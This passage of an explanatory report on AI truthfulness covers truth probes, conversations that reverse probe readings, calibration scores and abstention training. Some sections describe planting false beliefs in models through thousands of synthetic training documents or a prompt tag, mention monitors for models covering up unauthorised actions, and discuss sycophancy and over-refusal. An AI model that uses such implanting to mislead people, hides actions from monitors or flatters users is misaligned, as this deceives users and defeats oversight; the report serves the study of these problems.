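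Post-training seems to make sycophancy harder to detect. In a separate comparison, probes trained on other types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the pretrained 70B model and 0.62 after post-training. Ying and colleagues also tried to change the model's answers by pushing its activations along the directions they had found. Directions specific to one type of truth made the model favour correct answers more strongly, but the general truth direction made it slightly worse. A probe may therefore detect a general truth signal that the model hardly uses when it answers.

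Researchers wrote the sentences in many of these tests, but an assistant's users need to know whether its own answers are true. Bhandari and colleagues studied models' own answers, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each trivia question, added "True" or "False" to each, and trained a probe to predict whether the added word was right. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the tendency of wrong answers to be longer, for example, did not help the probe.

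After training on TriviaQA questions, these probes scored between 0.68 and 0.74 on a second question set and between 0.57 and 0.68 on a third, which asks about obscure people and things. Conventional probes did better on TriviaQA in two of the three models but worse in five of the six tests on new questions. This fits the suspicion that probes often rely on quirks of their training questions, although the two types of probe also read activations at different points in the text.

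The best of these probes would be about as useful as the flags that caught six out of ten errors in the earlier example, and the worst would be little better than flagging answers at random. Commercial assistants are far larger than these models, so probes might work better on them.

Some of the remaining errors may come from classifying every statement as either true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes with more than two categories performed substantially better than true-or-false probes, and the best of them also transferred better to new data.

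### How a conversation can reverse the reading

A probe that works on isolated questions can fail partway through a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B with yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it some reversed answers. The probe's readings also reversed, which suggests the probe had been tracking the expected answer rather than the true one.

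Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe on data that included opposite-day examples, so that it would stay accurate during the game. They then gave the model a ready-made conversation in which an assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Afterwards, the probe still rated answers about general science correctly, but on questions related to the conversation it rated the false answers as more factual than the true ones. The model's own accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

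In another script, two language models argue about whether they are conscious. The readings swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model "believes". That distinction matters for the theory but doesn't help users much, because a monitor built on the probe would still label false statements as true in the kind of conversation where a warning is most needed. They tested only a few conversations. The effect was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4B version, so larger models may be more prone to it.

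### Planting false facts

Researchers can also train a model to accept a falsehood and test whether its internal representations still mark it as false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B and one claim at a time. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F, and another was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, another language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. Slocum and colleagues then trained the target model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

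For most types of claim, the models used the false fact in related tasks as well as repeating it. Slocum and colleagues tested the cake claim, for example, by asking for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of its maintenance budget. The models also mostly stood by the false fact when told that their training had included something false, and through four rounds of argument with another model. Extra reasoning made little difference. In one test, Qwen3-32B changed its position partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time.

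Claims that clash with basic knowledge were more fragile. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues then trained a standard truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions. It mostly classed the planted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. The probe gave similar readings when the researchers had merely stated the claim in a persuasive prompt, though these models often dropped the claim under pressure. A reading of "true" can therefore reflect temporary acceptance of a claim rather than deep belief.

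In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe to separate true claims from false ones, and tested it each time on a claim left out of its training. The probe caught most of the falsehoods, but missed every invented event dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five dated before then. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have picked up on this, which may explain some of its successes.

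Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to build a single model that would accept any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents covering up to 10,000 false facts, with each document's fact placed in the tag. When they put new false facts in the tag and asked simple questions about them, the model treated the facts as true 86% of the time, up from 9% before training.

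The Jacobian lens translates activations from a model's middle layers into words. In the original model, it showed words such as "false" and "wrong" when the tag held a false fact. In the trained model, these words appeared no more for false facts than for true ones. Yet the trained model held up less well when challenged than models trained on a single false fact, so the belief again looked firmer in the internal reading than in the model's behaviour.

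Popular myths probably enter models in much the same way, so even a good truth probe would likely rate a myth as true if the training text seldom corrects it.

### True in a story, false in the world

Training text also contains novels, film plots and fan sites, so a model has to learn that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor without treating Mordor as a real place. Ying and colleagues labelled such statements true. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) instead treats fictional statements as neither true nor false, because they refer to things that don't exist. Ying and colleagues' probes carried over between fiction and fact, so the signal common to both seems to track whether a statement is right in its own setting, and it would not show a user whether that setting is real.

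Models have information about whether something is real or fictional. Sutradhar and Roger asked models this about various things, including Hogwarts and a made-up Ondari River. The original Qwen3-8B could tell real things from fictional ones, but training a single false fact into it damaged this ability. Within a conversation, clearly framing a story as fiction helps keep the probe's readings stable. When Lampinen and colleagues had Gemma's side of a conversation tell a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings on related questions barely changed, unlike after the chakra conversation.

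A label has much less effect when the text is part of training. *FictionalQA* (2025) trained models on realistic documents about invented events, and the models got better at answering questions about those events. They learned more from varied documents than from bare lists of the same facts, although some of the improvement may have come from learning the general character of the fictional data.

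Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every training document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The warning reduced the effect of only the most blatantly false claims. When asked directly, models easily identified such documents as untrustworthy, but they still absorbed the plausible claims in them. Models did not absorb the claims when the researchers instead trained them on conversations in which they were instructed to pretend that the claims were true. Marking a false document as false before training on it may therefore not be enough, and it is safer for developers to leave it out.

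### What internal monitors can do now

A linear probe takes much less computation than a consistency check, since each reading is a single weighted sum. But it needs the model's activations. Researchers can get these from open models, while people who use ChatGPT or Claude have to rely on the company to run the probe and show them the result. On current evidence, a company could reasonably use a probe to flag doubtful answers to simple factual questions. Presenting an unflagged answer as verified would be a mistake, especially late in a long conversation or after the user has pushed for a particular answer.

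Tools that turn activations into words are improving. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a new version of the Jacobian lens that more reliably identifies the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic now puts more effort into such tools. Monitors that read only a model's answers and written reasoning may miss more as models do more of their work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, mainly to detect misconduct, such as a model covering up actions it was not allowed to take, rather than ordinary factual mistakes. Lindsey says the tools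 are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence even for that purpose.

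## How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy

People who use ChatGPT or Claude can ask the model how sure it is, or ask the same question again and compare the answers. Neither method requires access to the model's activations, which users don't have. Developers can also look at the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote. Researchers can compare the confidence estimate from each method with how often the model is right.

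### Token probability and stated confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often use an average per token instead.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRACE* that averaging token probabilities can hide a low probability on the one token that matters, such as a digit or a name. Suppose a model gives nine tokens of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.99 each, but gives the tenth, a year, only 0.2. The whole answer has a probability of 0.18, but the geometric average per token is 0.84, which looks fairly safe.

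Xu and colleagues compared many ways of scoring the same answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They measured how well each method told right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average token probability scored 0.72, and a method that tracks how uncertainty changes along the answer scored 0.79. No method scored above 0.67 on TruthfulQA, the test of popular myths.

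Stated confidence is easier to get, because users of any assistant can ask for a percentage or read hedges such as "probably" in the answer. But the model generates the percentage as text, like the rest of its answer, so the number may reflect how people usually talk about confidence more than anything about that particular answer.

### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that gives the same answer every time seems surer than one that keeps changing it. Comparing answers word for word would miss this, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore compare meanings. They ask a model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and use another language model to group the answers. Two answers go in the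 same group if each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. This is the simple version, which only needs the answers themselves. The full version also uses the model's token probabilities, and the two perform about equally well.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a bridge opened, and it answers 1932 six times, 1930 three times and 1934 once. Each group of identical answers adds −p ln p to the entropy H, where p is the group's share of the answers. The three groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so H is about 0.90. Ten different years would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten answers were the same, H would be 0, because p would be 1 and ln 1 is 0.

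Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.79 at picking out wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.70 for a method that had the model judge whether its own answer was true. The models in these tests, such as Llama 2, are now old. Semantic entropy also makes mistakes when it groups answers by meaning. When Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998" to a question about the launch of a television service, the method counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

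A falsehood that a model repeats ten times gets an H of 0, the same as a truth repeated ten times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help with such errors, which are common in some tests. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) found question sets on which nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic entropy gives all unanimous answers the same score, so it is no better than chance at separating the true ones from the false. Ma and colleagues' alternative, which uses the raw numbers from which a model calculates its token probabilities, scored between 0.59 and 0.67 on these answers. The same weakness appears on TruthfulQA's popular myths, where *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a score of only 0.58 for semantic entropy.

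Asking a model to say when it is uncertain can reveal some doubt that repeating the question misses. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, rephrased factual questions and varied the instructions to see which wrong answers would change in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Of the questions the models got wrong, 36% stayed wrong under every variation, with no sign of doubt. When one of the instructions included "If uncertain, say: I don't know", that share fell to 4%, because the models expressed doubt at least once on most of these questions. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the errors that remained.

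Kim and colleagues call these persistent errors "confabulations", but Farquhar and colleagues use the word for errors that change from one attempt to the next. The two papers' results on "confabulations" are therefore about nearly opposite kinds of error.

### Measuring the match

To check calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, for example 70–79% and 80–89%. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

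ECE = Σ (n/N) × |confidence − accuracy|

Here n is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total. The Brier score doesn't use bins. For each answer it takes the stated confidence p, subtracts 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)², where y is 1 or 0

For discrimination, researchers use the same 0.5-to-1 score as for truth probes, counting ties as half.

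Three imaginary models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. A user gains 1 point from relying on a right answer and loses 3 from relying on a wrong one, so relying on an answer gains points on average only if its chance of being right is above 75%. The user treats each model's stated confidence as the chance that its answer is right.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | Discrimination | User's result |
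|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 (70 right) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 90% on 60 (54 right), 40% on 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 36 |
| C | 95% on 60 (54 right), 80% on 40 (16 right) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.79 | −20 |

Model A, like the one Yona and colleagues imagine, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Its user ignores all its answers and scores zero points. Model B is also perfectly calibrated, but its user can pick out 60 answers that are mostly right. Model C sorts its answers as well as B does but overstates its confidence, which gives it an ECE of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.19. Its user relies on all 100 answers and loses 20 points.

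Someone who knew model C's record could treat its 95% as 90% and its 80% as 40%, and do as well as with model B. Correcting model A's numbers this way would not help, because it gives every answer the same one. Overconfidence is therefore easier to correct than poor discrimination, provided someone has checked enough answers to similar questions.

ECE can be misleading on its own because a model can bring it close to zero by always stating its average accuracy, as A does. It also changes with the choice of bins. A model gets its best expected Brier score by stating the true chance that each answer is right. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21 and stating 90% gives 0.25, where lower is better. But the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

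### The numbers models give

Some recent models do well when asked to state their confidence as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

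Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with honest confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, but it tied with Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places, so it is a weak example. Flash-Lite is a better example because it did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. Users therefore can't assume that a new model's percentages are better than an old one's.

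Models that state the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a short test of reading charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Claude Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol but stated an average confidence of only 89%.

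Models can be badly overconfident about harder tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to settle them. The researchers removed 13 unsuitable problems. The stated probabilities implied that the model would settle about 54 of the remaining 87, but it settled nine.

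| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that stating 50% for every problem would have scored. But discrimination was 0.71, so a mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with the problems the model rated highest. This is roughly model C's situation. The 0.71 is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes.

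The model probably looks more overconfident here than it would on a random set of problems, because it chose the ones that looked easiest to it, and those will include many that it misjudged. These figures also don't carry over to everyday factual questions, because predicting whether one can solve a problem is a different task from judging a finished answer.

### How post-training affects calibration

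Post-training made GPT-4 less well calibrated, and it does the same to newer open models even as it makes them more accurate. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after post-training on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They took each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters. These are the results for the larger model in each of the three families:

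| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Post-trained models normally work in a chat format that marks which words are the user's and which are the assistant's. The researchers also ran these models without the chat format and found that, on average, post-training itself added 13 percentage points to the expected calibration error (ECE) and the chat format added about 3 more. Even when asked to state their confidence, the post-trained models were worse calibrated than the pretrained ones.

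Models state more confidence in an answer when the chat format presents it as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the same answer twice, once as the assistant's words and once as the user's. When the answer appeared as the assistant's, the average stated percentage was 18 points higher. When models used phrases from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers, the difference was 27 points. Sycophancy would have had the opposite effect, since a sycophantic model should favour the user's answer. Pasting an assistant's answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be right may therefore be a useful precaution.

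Post-training can make a model's stated confidence a worse match for its accuracy, probably in part because the reward models that score its answers often give higher scores to confident ones, whether or not they are correct. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) also attributes the problem to the training of reasoning models, which often rewards only whether the final answer is right. Developers can instead use rewards that take stated confidence into account.

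### Whether reasoning helps

Evidence is mixed on whether writing out long working before answering makes reasoning models' stated confidence more accurate. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. The score improved between the low and standard settings but not beyond that, and part of the gain may reflect better answers rather than better estimates of confidence.

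Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied the working itself, using seven models and five sets of questions in mathematics, science, law and other subjects. They wanted to know whether a model's words match its internal confidence, which is a separate matter from whether they match its accuracy. Another model rated how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers then estimated internal confidence in three ways:

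- from the probabilities of the tokens in the step
- from those probabilities combined with the model's activations
- from how often the model wrote a consistent step when it started again from the same point

A step whose wording scores 0.9 for decisiveness and whose internal confidence is 0.6 gets a faithfulness score of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The two models that Gani and colleagues report in most detail averaged between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on the estimate. Their decisiveness was also a poor guide to accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 63% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and its working scored 0.83 for decisiveness. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it got 6% right, but its working still scored 0.68.

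Training a model to reason can make it sound more doubtful without lowering its internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. On graduate-level questions, decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while both estimates of internal confidence rose slightly. The trained version may have picked up DeepSeek-R1's phrases of self-doubt as a habit of style, and a model that learned to reason through rewards might behave differently. Prompting reasoning models to express their uncertainty faithfully barely changed the scores.

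Readers shouldn't take an assistant's hesitation and self-correction as a sign that its answer is especially doubtful or especially well checked.

### What a model means by "very likely"

Assistants usually express doubt in words rather than percentages, and people have fairly stable ideas of what these words mean. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected 115 phrases from psychology studies, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. They then prompted GPT-4o to use such phrases in its answers, and worked out which number for each phrase best predicted whether the answers were right. These are some of the results on SciQ, a set of science questions:

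| Phrase | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

On these figures, a reader who took GPT-4o's "very likely" in its ordinary sense would trust the answer far too much, and "I think" would be a better sign of a correct answer than "almost certain".

The individual numbers deserve little weight, though. GPT-4o is an old model, and these values come from one set of questions. If the values measured accuracy, "likely" would always mark a wrong answer, which is hard to believe. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" have exactly the same value, and every GPT-4o value in the published table is a multiple of 1/31. This suggests that the numbers are positions on a scale from the least to the most reliable phrase, rather than the share of correct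 answers.

The ranking of phrases is more useful. With values fitted to GPT-4o, its phrases scored 0.70 for discrimination on the science questions, slightly better than two common measures based on token probability. Values fitted to one model scored between 0.60 and 0.72 on others, so models seem to use these phrases in partly similar ways. A company could use a table of these values to translate its model's hedges into words that people would read correctly. It would have to make a new table for each model and check it on the questions users ask.

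### Whether there is one confidence to report

A model can express its confidence "faithfully" only if it has a confidence to express. Gani and colleagues suggest that it may not have a single one, because their three estimates disagreed about the same text. Across whole pieces of working, the decisiveness of the words correlated at 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with the one from repeated attempts. *Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) found a sharper conflict in a very small model with half a billion parameters. Agreement among its answers scored 0.66 for discrimination, while token probability scored 0.41, which means that token probability tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. The finding that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it also suggests that the model may have no single level of confidence.

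The methods should disagree somewhat because they measure different things. Token probability partly reflects how predictable the wording is, while repeated answers show how consistent the meaning is. Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers convert each estimate to a scale from 0 to 1. Gani and colleagues, for example, divide their token-based measure by eight and cap the result at 1. But differences of scale can't explain most of the gap between correlations of 0.63 and 0.10, so the objection still counts against any claim that a model's words do or don't match "its" confidence. Such a claim has to specify the measure, as Yona and colleagues do when they define a model's uncertainty by how often it would contradict itself.

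The objection is much weaker against calibration, which compares a stated number with the model's record of right and wrong answers. A weather forecaster may combine readings from several instruments that disagree, and people can still check how often it rains when the forecast is 70%. An assistant could combine signals in the same way to produce its percentage. Kim and colleagues' results favour combining signals, because each worked best on a different kind of error. Verbal hedges were the best guide to answers the model would admit doubting. Methods that compared repeated answers were best at correcting errors that depended on the phrasing, and internal signals were the best of the three at detecting errors that persisted.

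### Publishing calibration alongside accuracy

Users could correct for a model's overconfidence if they knew how its stated confidence had compared with its accuracy, but developers seldom publish this. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) examined the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports for all nine gave results on dozens of tests, but none included calibration, though OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

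Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that every test result should come with a calibration score. This would take little extra work, because most tests already mark each answer right or wrong, and the tester can ask the model for its confidence. They consider discrimination less useful in practice, because a ranking doesn't show how often answers given with 80% confidence are right. That is true of model C, but a calibration score alone would make models A and B look equally good, so developers should publish both calibration and discrimination scores.

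Long answers are harder to score because they can mix true and false claims. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, asked GPT-4 each question three more times, and measured the semantic entropy of the answers. This method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but it required several extra runs of the model for every claim.

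## Training models to say they do not know

A confidence estimate doesn't help someone who never sees it. Most people ask an assistant a question once and read the reply, so the model has to say in the reply when it doesn't know. Developers can teach a model to do this in post-training by showing it examples of abstention or by rewarding it for abstaining at the right times. They can also leave the model as it is and train a second program to withhold the model's doubtful answers.

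### Learning from examples

*R-Tuning* (2023) describes an early method in which a developer asks a model many questions with known answers and notes which ones it gets right. The developer then trains the model on the same questions, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. Models trained this way got better at declining questions they couldn't answer, including kinds of questions that weren't in the training examples.

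The examples suit only the model that produced them. Reusing them could teach a model with more knowledge to doubt things it knows or, worse, teach a model with less knowledge to sound sure of things it doesn't know. A single attempt is also a rough test of knowledge, since a lucky guess produces an "I am sure" example.

### Rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts rather than on prepared examples. The model answers the same question several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the attempts that score above average more likely. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, this encourages guessing for the same reason ordinary tests do. *TruthRL*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, instead gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

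Suppose a model tries a question eight times and gives two right answers, four wrong ones and two replies of "I don't know". One common form of training compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other seven. If the reward is higher than that average, the model becomes more likely to give that kind of reply in future, and if it is lower, the model becomes less likely to do so.

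| Reply | Difference with rewards of 1 and 0 | Difference with rewards of +1, 0 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.86 | +1.43 |
| Wrong answer | −0.29 | −0.86 |
| "I don't know" | −0.29 | +0.29 |

With rewards of 1 and 0, training discourages "I don't know" just as much as a wrong answer. The third reward makes training encourage "I don't know" on this question, though less than it encourages a right answer.

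The method fails when all eight attempts are wrong. They all earn −1, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from a question on which it should have abstained. The model has to say "I don't know" at least occasionally before training can encourage that answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jha and colleagues that ran into limits of this kind on open-ended questions. A developer can avoid this by starting with some examples of abstention and adding rewards afterwards.

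*TruthRL* reports fewer hallucinations than training with a right-or-wrong reward, on several sets of factual questions and in models from more than one family. But its rewards are fixed, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore earns more on average than saying "I don't know" whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong, so a model that maximized this reward would still give answers with a 55% chance of being right. The user who lost 10 points on each wrong answer needed that chance to be about 91%.

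Terven and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, to adjust when it answers based on a confidence threshold τ stated in each question. The threshold is similar to the stated penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. A right answer earned 1 − τ points, a wrong one lost τ, and abstaining earned 0, so answering scored better on average than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right was above τ. At a threshold of 0.85, one wrong answer cancelled the points from more than five right ones.

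They trained the model with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and tested it with two new ones, 0.65 and 0.85. They ran each of four training variants three times. Some variants involved comparing more attempts at once or repeating each question under several thresholds, and one used a fixed penalty regardless of the stated threshold. None of the changes consistently improved the results, so the experiment doesn't show that matching the penalty to the stated threshold is better than ignoring the threshold. The experiment was small, though, with 504 training questions on a single machine, and a company with far more computing power might get a clearer result.

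### Rewards for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a number for its confidence, and they reward both. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81.

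Let p be the chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is then

E = p − p(q − 1)² − (1 − p)q²

Multiplying out the squares gives 2pq − q², which is the same as

E = p² − (q − p)²

The model controls q, and the second term can only lower the reward, so the best choice is q = p. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49 if it states 70%, 0.45 if it states 90% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

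With honest confidence, the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also earns more on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If one date has a 70% chance of being right and another has a 20% chance, the expected reward with honest confidence is 0.49 for the first and 0.04 for the second.

Without the c at the front of the formula, the model could get a perfect score on every question by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. The squared penalty matters too. Statisticians often score forecasts with a logarithmic penalty, −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. For any given answer, stating honest confidence also gives the best expected reward under this penalty, but the penalty has no upper limit. If it replaced the squared one, an answer given with honest 50% confidence would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The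 model would do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, for a reward of 0.

The reward also favours a model that can tell which of its answers are more likely to be right. The three imaginary models in the calibration example each got 70 answers right out of 100. Model A, which stated 70% every time, would earn 0.49 per question. Model B, which stated 90% for its better answers and 40% for the rest, would earn 0.55. Model C, which was overconfident, would earn 0.48. To earn more, model A would have to find some way to tell which of its answers are doubtful.

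Damani and colleagues found that models trained with this reward were much better calibrated than models trained with the ordinary reward, which scores only correctness, and no less accurate. This held both for the kinds of questions used in training and for new kinds. Training with the ordinary reward made calibration worse, which fits the overconfidence of reasoning models.

The main advantage for users is that they can choose their own confidence threshold, because none has to be set during training. The model always gives its best answer with an estimated probability that it is right, so someone checking a drug dose can require 95% while someone settling a bet accepts 60%. The reward trains the model to state its true chance of being right, but doesn't ensure that it can estimate that chance accurately, so it may still repeat a popular myth with high confidence.

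### Holding back doubtful answers

Terven and colleagues had more success when they left Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions four times each, and the selector learned from those 8,000 answers to predict which were right. Its input was only the question and the model's answer, without the correct answer. At test time, the system showed an answer if the selector's estimate was above a threshold and replied "I don't know" otherwise.

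They compared the selector with a filter that needs less compute. The filter asks the original model whether its answer is true and adjusts the resulting probability to match past accuracy. On new questions from TriviaQA, which also supplied the training questions, the selector raised coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, from 20.2% to 30.9%. It cut selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, from 23.0% to 14.5%.

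Per thousand questions, the filter shows about 156 right answers and 46 wrong ones, while the selector shows about 264 right and 45 wrong. The selector thus shows over a hundred more right answers with about the same number of mistakes, without adding to the model's knowledge. The grading was strict, since an answer had to match one on a list, but the improvement held up when people checked a sample of the grades.

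The selector did much worse on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. It still beat the filter, but its average score was below zero, so refusing every question would have scored higher. Terven and colleagues had trained and adjusted the selector on TriviaQA alone. They cite earlier work by Kamath and colleagues where a similar program benefited from seeing some questions of another kind, so a broader training set might help. A company that trained a selector on one kind of question would be unwise to rely on it for another without testing it again.

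Statistical techniques called conformal methods can guarantee a limit on errors, provided new questions resemble the ones the developer used to set them up. A guarantee that no more than 5% of questions will receive a wrong answer still allows a much larger share of the answers users see to be wrong. For example, a system that answers only 10 questions in 100 and gets 5 of them wrong meets the guarantee, even though half its answers are false.

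### The right answers that abstention loses

All of these methods can make a model abstain on questions it would have got right. Some of this loss is unavoidable even with perfect calibration. Suppose model B shows only the answers in which it has at least 75% confidence. It shows 60 answers, 54 of them right, and withholds 40, 16 of them right. Of the answers the user sees, 90% are right instead of 70%, but the user never sees the 16 correct answers that were withheld. Recovering them would require better discrimination or more knowledge.

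As with flagged answers, whether the trade is worth making depends on the stakes. The 40 withheld answers would help a user only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than two-thirds of the benefit from a right one. Users can make that choice themselves if the model gives a hedged answer, but not if it simply says "I don't know."

Other losses occur when a model abstains more often than its chance of being right warrants. GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA give an idea of how large this loss can be. When told that only right answers would count, it got nearly 6 more questions right per hundred, though some of those were probably lucky guesses. It also gave about 62 more answers per hundred questions, and more than nine in ten of these were wrong, so most of its abstentions on these hard questions were sensible.

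The same habit would do more harm on easier questions. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* describes results for 2025 models on FACTS, a group of tests from Google. On questions about stored knowledge, GPT-5 declined 13% and got 55.7% of the whole set right, or 64.3% of the questions it attempted. Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45%. Hacks/Hackers suggests that a newsroom might prefer the model that declines more often, but the refusal rate alone doesn't show whether Claude declined too often. That depends on how many of the declined questions it could have answered correctly.

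### How current models compare

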